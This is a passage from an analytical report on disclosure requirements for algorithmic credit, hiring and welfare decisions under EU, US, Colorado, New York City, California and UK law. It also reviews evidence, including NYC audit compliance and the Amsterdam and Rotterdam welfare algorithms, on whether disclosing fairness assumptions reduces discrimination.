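The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a poor risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her.

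The Court of Justice held that the woman had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. An expert appointed by a Viennese court had thought that the company should instead hand over its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check her own. The Court also required the company to explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had sent her. The purpose is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

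For our lender, the procedure and principles surely include adding 10,000 to women's incomes, but they may not include its reasons. The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could tell our applicant that it would have refused her if she had earned 29,000, or if it had recorded her as a man. Both statements are true and useful, but they change only her data, not the lender's choices, so she wouldn't learn that the lender would also have refused her if it had counted shorter hours as a fair influence.

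The right is also limited to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Court eased this limit in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by treating a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence could still fall outside the rule.

### Credit denial notices and state laws in the US

The US has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its oldest relevant rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If our lender refuses a man who earns 39, it can truthfully write that his income is too low for the loan. He would not learn from that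 notice that a woman with the same income would have got the loan.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone much further by making deployers of high-risk systems assess and manage the risk of discrimination. The state repealed it in May 2026 after pushback from industry and a lawsuit by the company x.AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement relies on notices to consumers and drops the impact assessments, in which a deployer might have had to defend its idea of fairness. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although x.AI signalled in May that it would seek an injunction.

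Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about their credit, job, housing, education, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain the system's part in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also correct wrong data and request a review by a trained human, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output and its material limitations.

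These duties cover the data and the role of the system, but not the value judgements. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, training data and known limitations, but don't have to report their fairness assumptions. The timing of notices also matters for counterfactual adjustments, because the detailed notice comes only after a refusal. The lender approved our applicant, so she would receive only the general notice, while the man refused at 39 would receive the detailed one.

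The state attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set 26 October for a public hearing on a draft. The draft goes further than the statute. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that deployers would have to give the principal reasons "with specificity" and describe what any human reviewers did. Deployers would be unable to use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor couldn't supply those reasons. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) adds that the notices would have to reveal any inferences or scores that led to the decision.

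An adjusted income is arguably an inference. If so, a woman refused a loan on an actual income of 29 would learn that the lender had treated it as 39. She could ask where the extra 10 came from, but would have no clear right to an answer. A separate Colorado privacy law requires some deployers to state whether they have evaluated a system for accuracy, fairness or bias. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the notice also covers the logic of the profiling. A lender could say it had done this evaluation after running a flip test, which misses every indirect effect, as earlier examples showed.

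New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, asks for numbers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of people selected. The impact ratio is that share divided by the share for the most selected group:

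$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose an employer applied the lender's method to test scores spread like the incomes in the filled record. If it adjusted for both pay and hours, it would select 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, for a ratio of 1. If it adjusted for pay only, it would select 200 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.4. The summary would show this gap but not that a choice about working hours caused it. Under the rival assumption about male counterparts, the ratio would again be 1, but the 500 women selected would be the ones rejected when the employer adjusted for both pay and hours. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to explain a low one.

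California has gone further than the other states in requiring businesses to offer people information about an automated system's logic and its role in the result when the system replaces human judgement in a significant decision. The state's privacy agency completed these regulations in 2025, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must also write a risk assessment that covers the system's logic, "including any assumptions or limitations". As with Annex IV, this could include the causal graph and the list of unfair pathways, but the readers are officials who request the document. Much lending also falls outside these rules, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law.

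### The UK's public register

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the only scheme here that requires organisations to publish their reasons for using a system. It applies to central government departments and some of their agencies when they use tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The requirement comes from government policy, not statute, and doesn't apply to private lenders.

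Each record lists the team responsible, its reasons for using the tool, the alternatives it considered, how staff take part in decisions, how people can appeal, the data the tool uses and the risks the team has identified. A department that used a counterfactual adjustment could explain its value judgements under several of these headings. But the template has no field for fairness assumptions, and "alternatives considered" normally refers to other tools or procedures, so a department could fill in that field fully without mentioning that it had considered and rejected treating a different pathway as unfair.

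### Who decides what counts as a trade secret

Every regime that gives individuals an explanation has to deal with trade secrets, and regimes differ mainly in who decides what can be withheld. In the Austrian case, national law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, but the person must receive at least some information.

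Colorado's act doesn't require a deployer to disclose trade secrets, and it lets the deployer make the first decision about what to withhold. The deployer must tell the consumer when it withholds something. The consumer then knows there is something to ask about, although only the attorney general can enforce the act. Developers must similarly notify deployers when they withhold information that deployers need for their own notices.

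The AI Act avoids much of the conflict by sending the detailed documents to authorities, which must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. This protects companies well but gives applicants little information. An official may read that the lender counts shorter working hours as an unfair influence but be unable to tell the women and men this policy affects. As argued earlier, such an entry reveals hardly anything of commercial value. If a lender claimed secrecy for it under the GDPR, the lender would have to persuade an authority or a judge that the entry does reveal something valuable.

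### Whether a lender may use sex or ethnicity at all

Data protection law restricts when an organisation may hold information about protected attributes, and discrimination law restricts when it may use that information in an adjustment.

The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, but not to data on sex. Our lender can therefore record applicants' sex under the ordinary rules. To record their ethnicity too, it would need one of the GDPR's exceptions or the AI Act's new Article 4a, which lets organisations process specially protected data to detect and correct bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extended this permission from developers of high-risk systems to developers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The European Commission had wanted to allow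 such processing where "necessary", but lawmakers kept the stricter requirement that it be "strictly necessary".

Article 4a's conditions fit an occasional test better than a permanent adjustment. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A lender that adjusts every new applicant's income never finishes correcting the bias, so it is doubtful whether Article 4a covers this practice. The ban on access by other parties could also hamper the outside audits recommended earlier. One useful condition is that the organisation must record why it needed the data. The GDPR separately forbids fully automated decisions based on specially protected data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.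 An organisation also cannot avoid these rules by inferring race from biometric data such as faces, because the AI Act bans systems that do this to individuals.

The adjustment may be unlawful even if the lender is permitted to hold the data. EU law bans less favourable treatment because of sex in the supply of goods and services, including loans. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use accurate statistics to charge women and men different premiums. A man refused a loan on an income of 39 could argue that the lender would have approved a woman with the same income. The lender might reply that the two are not in a comparable position, because the woman's sex has lowered her income. Bothmann and colleagues make essentially this argument. The lender might also rely on the rule that member states may allow measures to compensate for disadvantages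 linked to sex. But in *Kalanke* (1995), an employment case, the Court rejected a scheme that gave women automatic priority, and adding 10 to every woman's income looks automatic too. No court appears to have ruled on a counterfactual adjustment, so a European lender that used one would be taking a real risk.

The risk is greater in the US. Regulation B generally bars lenders from considering sex or race when they assess creditworthiness and, outside mortgages, usually bars them from asking about either. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that applied the lender's rule to test scores would therefore break the law, whether it called the rule an adjustment or a lower threshold for women.

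US law has left more room for a different approach, which looks for a better model that doesn't use the protected attribute. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe the three steps of a disparate impact case, which challenges a neutral-looking rule:

1. The applicant shows that the rule produces a gap between groups.
2. The lender argues that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
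3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller gap.

Such alternatives often exist, because many models can be equally accurate overall but approve different people. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding one is computationally hard in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to matter in practice. In their tests, generating many models at random and comparing them sometimes reduced the gap between groups without reducing accuracy. Because this approach only addresses group gaps, it doesn't provide the guarantee to individuals that counterfactual fairness does.

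### The legal risk of candour

Suppose the man refused at 39 sues in the US. He needs to show that the lender took sex into account, which is written in the first line of its disclosure record. If the lender had kept no record, it would still have broken the same rule, but he might never have found out. The more exactly the lender describes its reference group and threshold, the easier his case becomes.

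Records of rejected alternatives carry a similar risk. Suppose a lender notes that a model without working hours predicts repayment equally well and approves more women, but keeps its existing model because switching would be inconvenient. A woman who brings a disparate impact case could use this note for the third step of her argument. Laufer and colleagues offer the lender some protection, because they argue that good figures on existing data don't prove an alternative would work. Their example is a useless rule that selects everyone in the old data who turned out well, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and leaves no gap between groups among the new applicants. They therefore want courts to ask how an alternative could reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants.

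Fear of lawsuits can discourage lenders from testing themselves, so Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests, provided that the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in pretend applicants. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is what a counterfactual audit normally involves. The lender also loses the protection if it voluntarily publishes the results, which discourages disclosure.

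Under European law, withholding information can instead count against an organisation. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system so opaque that they couldn't tell why. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it added that refusing to give a rejected job applicant any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. A European lender with an unexplained gap between women and men therefore has a reason to keep records. Some American law creates a similar incentive. Under employment rules in force in California since October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were, and what it did about the results.

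Federal policy has made the American imbalance worse. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its lending rules and to restrict special credit programmes based on race or sex. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so employees can still bring disparate impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, and state laws remain in force. But a lender whose unadjusted model refuses most women now faces less risk of federal enforcement, while the rules against disparate treatment still apply to one that adjusts women's incomes to prevent those refusals.

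Staying silent about an unlawful adjustment doesn't make it lawful, and a court can order a company to hand over its code and emails. A US lender should take legal advice before it adopts an adjustment that uses sex or race. If the adjustment is unlawful, the lender should choose another method that it can describe honestly. The fullest counterfactual disclosures will therefore probably come from research, internal testing or places where the law clearly permits the adjustment.

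### Who must tell what to whom

The last column shows the legal position in December 2026. "Partly" means that a required entry could cover the value judgements, although the law doesn't explicitly mention them.

| Law | Who discloses | To whom | What | Value judgements | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: technical documentation | Developers of high-risk systems | Authorities and certifying bodies | Design choices, rationale, assumptions, tests for discrimination | Partly | December 2027 |
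| AI Act: instructions for use | Developers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Accuracy, risks, results for groups where appropriate | No | December 2027 |
| AI Act: impact assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers | Market authority | Groups affected, risks of harm, oversight, complaints | Partly | December 2027 |
| AI Act: right to explanation | Deployers | People who consider themselves harmed | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear | August 2026 on paper |
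| GDPR | Organisations making fully automated decisions | The person concerned | Procedure and principles applied to their data | The rule, but probably not the reasons for it | Already |
| US credit denial notice | Lenders | Refused applicants | Specific principal reasons | No | Already |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers | Everyone affected; more for those refused or given worse terms | Use and role of the system, data sources, rights | No | January 2027 |
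| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | The public and candidates | Selection rates and impact ratios | No | Already |
| California: access to information | Businesses, with exemptions for much lending | The person concerned | Logic of the system and its role in the result | The rule, but probably not the reasons for it | January 2027 for existing systems |
| California: risk assessment | Businesses, with the same exemptions | Officials, on request | Logic, assumptions, limitations, risks | Partly | End of 2027 for existing uses |
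| UK recording standard | Central government | The public | Purpose, alternatives, data, oversight, risks | Partly | Already, as policy |

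## How is disclosure expected to reduce discrimination, and what is the evidence?

None of the laws described above requires a lender to tell the public which influences of sex it counts as unfair. Whether lenders should disclose this voluntarily, and whether legislators should require them to, depends largely on whether disclosure would lead to fewer unfair decisions.

Bothmann and colleagues think transparency is needed because technical safeguards run out at this point. If the answers to their normative questions are discriminatory, no better algorithm can repair the result. They therefore want the answers to be transparent and widely debated, especially where the decisions are critical. They have some reason for optimism, because people outside machine learning already answer questions of this kind. But they don't explain how the debate would change what happens to an applicant. It could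 do so in at least four ways:

| Route | Expected steps | Fails unless |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | An analyst has to write "we count shorter hours as a fair influence", finds this hard to defend, and changes it | The choice is still open when the analyst writes it down |
| Challenge | Experts or applicants read the record and object, and the deployer changes the system | The deployer has to act on good objections |
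| Enforcement | A regulator or court reads the record, finds a breach and orders a change | Someone checks the record against a legal standard |
| Refusal | Buyers or applicants compare records and avoid the worse system, so its developer improves it | Readers understand the record and have somewhere else to go |

All four routes depend on a specific record. If only a fifth of deployers write one, disclosure can't do much about the rest, unless some of them withdraw their systems to avoid writing one. The routes can also reinforce each other because an analyst who expects a regulator to read an entry will probably think harder about it.

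### Do people write their assumptions down?

*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews of about an hour each with 22 people who build, manage or study machine learning systems. The interviewers asked participants how they identify and handle assumptions at work, then had them analyse short passages from the published documentation of three large language models.

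Most participants recorded assumptions informally. Some organisations wanted them in a separate section of a requirements document, while people elsewhere added them to a change log in passing. Neither practice came with instructions on what to write. A couple of participants mentioned dedicated "assumptions trackers", but one of them said staff used these only for simple descriptions. Staff rarely updated the documents after acting on an assumption. One technical lead described rewriting an assumption several times to make it short and clear, and later forgetting the original thought.

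A bigger problem for fairness is that participants typically looked for assumptions when a result surprised them, for example when a model performed suspiciously well. A model that reproduces a familiar gap between women and men is unlikely to surprise anyone. One participant said that a team may look less closely at patterns involving demographic groups if the patterns match what the team expected. Teams may therefore not reconsider their assumptions when an unfair influence looks normal.

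Teams can also write documentation instead of reconsidering their decisions. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that teams had to follow with a plan for controlling the risks. Some staff objected that even a horrific system would pass, because its developers could always write a plan. Readers can also skim the documentation. A lead data scientist admitted treating the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions".

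Mothilal and colleagues chose these 22 people from 52 volunteers, partly for their experience, so the sample is not representative. The researchers also acknowledge that the topic of the interviews may have made participants sound more proactive than they are. Ordinary practice could therefore be worse. We also can't tell from the interviews whether a better form would have changed any decision.

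Mothilal and colleagues suggest linking each assumption to the goal it is meant to support. They distinguish assumptions about what the goal means, whether the chosen action is appropriate, and whether the action will achieve the goal. Suppose our lender's goal is to give women the decisions they would get as men, and it adds 10 to their incomes. It assumes that this goal covers the effect of shorter hours, that adjusting incomes is an acceptable way to reach it, and that 10 is the right amount. An objector can say which of these three assumptions is wrong, which they could not do if the lender disclosed only that "we corrected for sex".

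*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar neglect of the difficult sections in a larger sample of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. An admission that a fairness claim depends on a contested judgement would normally belong under limitations or evaluation. But most of these models don't make decisions about people, so a blank section isn't always a serious omission.

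### Do organisations publish what the law requires?

The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, although it requires disclosure of selection rates, not value judgements. The city expects published audits to help job seekers avoid biased tools, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer ones. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of this idea, in which 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking for its audit report and its notice to candidates. Of the 391 employers in the final figures, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice. Only 11 had published both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers read it.

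The 95% of employers that didn't publish an audit didn't necessarily break the law. An employer must publish one only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". When the team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that company's practice, but nobody knows whether its human recruiters are any fairer.

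The evidence also doesn't support the part of the theory about job seekers. Even with an hour of training, which ordinary applicants don't get, the students often found nothing in the time allowed, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. There were 13 distinct reports among the 18, and the researchers judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Most of the sampled employers hire graduates of one university, so compliance may differ in other parts of the job market.

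Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every audit published up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had audits they could find, although an industry report estimates that over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. Such software often includes automated screening, but the law does not cover all such screening.

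The two studies' findings seem to conflict, partly because the studies count different things. *Null Compliance* reports that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the informal threshold that US agencies use as a sign of possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below that threshold. An audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues' study also covers many more audits.

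Missing data make both sets of figures less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the ratios leave those applicants out. Suppose an employer selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 women whose sex it knows, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants gave no answer. If all 50 were women and the employer rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If all 50 were women and it selected them, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind these ranges is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

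### Does anyone check?

New York City didn't check the published audits properly for the first two years. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

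The department relied on complaints to find violations, but many complaints may never have reached it. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, staff misrouted 75% of the calls, and those callers never got through to the department. We can therefore infer little about applicants' satisfaction from a low number of complaints. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing and interviews with companies about their tools. Enforcement may improve, but the published figures come from a period when employers had little reason to fear inspection.

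The same question of who checks applies to public agencies' own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit, which examined New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its March 2026 report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but this may reflect either better reporting or an increase in the number of tools.

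Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers publish their audit results. Forcing an employer to change would take a separate discrimination claim, and the risk of such a claim gives employers a reason not to publish a bad result. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

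Comparing audits over time doesn't help much either. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. Employers often gave no version number for the tool, so a higher ratio might reflect better software, different applicants or different data.

### Can buyers use what developers tell them?

A city that buys software has more power than a job seeker, because it can refuse to sign the contract. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the FactSheet, a form designed for such buyers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, uses it to ask vendors 23 open-ended questions about their AI systems. The researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

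They used a three-point scale, from little or no relevant information to substantive disclosure. Sixteen FactSheets got the top score for intended use and its limits, and 22 got the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance. None of the results that vendors did report came from a publicly available dataset, so a city couldn't easily compare two products. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing the time its customers saved on writing reports.

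The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors often saw the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. One buyer was always thinking about training data because of the risk to women and people of colour, while another did not care how the system worked as long as it solved the problem. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked that the forms were complete, so a vendor could pass with answers that would not help anyone judge whether its system was fair.

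Kuehnert and colleagues are more positive about the form as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, which lets a buyer ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one agency said a vendor had answered openly because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. Vendors may be franker in private, but applicants can't challenge an answer they never see. An agency could ask for a full private answer before it signs and publish the value judgements afterwards, when the vendor has less to lose.

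The study didn't measure whether any agency rejected a biased system because of a FactSheet. It also covers forms that vendors weren't legally required to complete. Mandatory questions might get better answers, although the New York experience gives little reason to expect this without inspections.

### Amsterdam: disclosure, testing and abandonment

Amsterdam is the most detailed case of a deployer that chose a definition of fairness, gave its reasons and then dropped the system when it failed. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to send to investigators. The model used 15 characteristics of applicants, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims. It did not use a causal graph, so the case isn't evidence of what happens when someone discloses one, but the city still had to decide what counts as fair.

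Amsterdam decided that wrongful investigations should affect an equal share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city considered the harm such an investigation does to an innocent person and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected a measure based only on the people the model flags because it thought this put too much emphasis on efficiency. The table gives the original model's results on four measures. "Wrongly flagged" means that the model selected someone whose application didn't warrant an investigation.

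| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who warranted no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

A reader who knew only that the city had "tested for bias" couldn't tell which of these rows the city meant. On the last measure, the model looks unfair to Dutch applicants.

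The city also consulted the people it planned to screen. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished magazine investigation, describes the city's meetings with the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates. After the council's first comments in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022, the council called for the whole experiment to stop, arguing that the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. The council could influence how the model worked but not whether the city should use one, which was arguably the more important value judgement.

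In the first test results, from May 2022, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team then reweighted the past cases used for training so that non-Western nationality was less strongly associated with errors. This removed most of the gap. From June to August 2023, the city tried the new model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

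The order of events suggests that testing contributed more to this outcome than openness did. The city's own analysts found the bias in 2022, and its pilot revealed the reversal. Reporters obtained the documents and code in 2023, and their investigation appeared in June 2025, long after the city had stopped. Openness may still have helped. Officials knew during the pilot that reporters had asked for their work, and a bad result is harder to ignore on a measure you have publicly called fair. The city had also set out to treat vulnerable groups better than its caseworkers did, so it had a standard that the project could fail to meet.

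Outside scrutiny did reveal problems. Lighthouse Reports worked with the city to rerun the tests for more groups and measures, and found that the new weights had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only for nationality. It could also no longer reproduce its split between training and test data, and some figures differed from those in its published bias report. A dated record of each version seems a modest requirement, given that one of Europe's most open cities can't fully reproduce its results.

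We can't say whether dropping Smart Check reduced discrimination. Caseworkers still screen applications, and the city's own comparison showed that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, the same groups that the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Stopping the model prevented a rise in unnecessary investigations but did not remove the caseworkers' bias.

The national Algorithm Register still has an entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, which lists three impact assessments and an end date of September 2023 but no start date. Residents can learn from the entry that the system existed, but its status, "out of use", doesn't explain why the city dropped it.

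### Rotterdam: outsiders expose a hidden system

Rotterdam used an algorithm to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the ranking took account of people's clothing and fluency in Dutch, and picked out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The reporters tested the model themselves, and their 2023 investigation found bias against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, among others. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the investigation eventually forced the city to suspend the system.

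Exposure seems to have had more effect here than in Amsterdam, probably because nobody inside had done the tests. But this account comes from the reporters, and the city may have had other reasons to stop. Journalists also choose systems that look suspicious, and a success makes a better story than an investigation that changes nothing. We can't infer from two Dutch cities how often exposure leads to correction.

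Rotterdam's case also depended on reporters having access to the system itself. If they had learned only that the city considered language fluency a fair influence, they could have criticised that choice but not measured its effect on migrants. In some other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such access. Few welfare recipients could do that, so a rule that relies on public challenge should give someone the means to test the system on their behalf.

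### An analogy from pay transparency

Economists have studied the effect of disclosure on discrimination more rigorously in pay reporting. Several countries require employers to report what they pay women and men, and some of these laws apply only to firms with more than a certain number of employees. Researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, before and after the law. These firms should otherwise be similar, so if the pay gap changes only above the threshold, the law is probably the cause.

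*Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to study a 2006 Danish law. The pay gap in the affected firms shrank by about 2 percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. A lender can similarly close its gap by adjusting men to the women's level. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) found no effect from a 2011 Austrian law that made larger firms write internal reports on pay. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than 0.4 percentage points.

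The Danish result shows that publishing figures can change how organisations treat people, even without a rule that forbids a gap, though the Austrian result shows that it may not. The two countries' laws and labour markets differ in too many ways to tell from comparing them which feature of a disclosure makes it work.

The analogy with pay reporting is weaker for value judgements. Most people agree that a smaller unexplained pay gap is better, but a lender that publishes its view that shorter hours are a fair influence on its decisions might persuade some readers that it was right. A worker who learns that colleagues earn more can ask for a raise or leave, whereas a refused applicant may never deal with the lender again. Publishing approval rates is the closest parallel to pay reporting, so the Danish study supports that part of the disclosure record better than the rest.

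### A study that could answer the question

None of the studies described here tests whether disclosing causal fairness assumptions reduces discrimination. They examine whether people write down, publish, check or use other kinds of information. A direct test could run as follows:

1. Recruit lenders that use automated decision systems and will share their decisions, and their applicants' sex, with researchers.
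2. Assign the lenders at random to three groups. One keeps its usual documentation, another writes the full disclosure record but keeps it private, and the last one writes and publishes it.
3. Agree in advance how to measure discrimination, using the same measures for every lender. If each lender could apply its own list of unfair pathways, it could improve its score by calling more of them fair.
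4. Record every decision for two years, including those of lenders that leave the record blank or withdraw their systems.
5. Compare the groups as originally assigned, and trace what led to each change, such as an analyst's doubts, a complaint or a regulator's letter.

The private group is meant to separate the effect of reconsideration from the effects of the other routes. If it improves as much as the group that publishes, most of the benefit comes from writing the record rather than publishing it. If only the group that publishes improves, the presence or prospect of outside readers must matter.

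The third step is the hardest because it involves the judgements that people dispute. The researchers could report several measures: the gap in approval rates, the results of flip tests, and the gap that remains under two or three causal graphs drawn by outside experts. Disclosure might reduce one measure and increase another, as the new weights did in Amsterdam. The study should also count unpaid loans.

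Size is another obstacle. Suppose approval gaps vary between lenders with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 2 points, about the size of the Danish effect, at the usual 5% significance level. For a comparison between two groups, each group would need

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times 8^2}{2^2}\approx 251$$

lenders. If the researchers also measured each lender's gap beforehand, and the earlier and later gaps had a correlation of 0.8, the number would fall to about 90 per group, or 270 in total. Few countries have that many suitable lenders, and those that volunteered would probably be unusually conscientious.

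A cheaper experiment could test reconsideration alone, by checking whether having to write a reason changes analysts' choices. Researchers could give several hundred analysts the same loan data, ask half of them to justify each pathway in writing before they build a model, and compare the decisions of the two groups' models. The experiment couldn't reproduce the pressure of a real product launch.

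Legislators might also be able to use new laws to test whether disclosure reduces discrimination. They could apply a disclosure duty first to lenders above a fixed size, as pay transparency laws do with employers, and collect approval data from smaller lenders as well. Comparing systems covered by the AI Act with the older ones it exempts would be misleading, because a bank that wanted to avoid disclosure could rush its system into use before the deadline.

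## Can a disclosure hide or excuse discrimination?

A disclosure record can mislead even if every entry in it is true. The lender might have tested its loans in twenty ways and recorded only the result that made it look best. It might explain its decisions truthfully but leave out the reason that matters. It might also state a discriminatory rule openly and treat that openness as a justification.

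### Reporting only the flattering result

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) takes its title from "p-hacking", the practice of trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A fairness hacker can get the result they want by adding or dropping groups under one fairness measure, or by switching measures for the same groups. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model to predict how much medical care people in a US survey would use, then compared racial groups on 12 measures. Four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people, so an engineer could cite an accurate figure for either claim.

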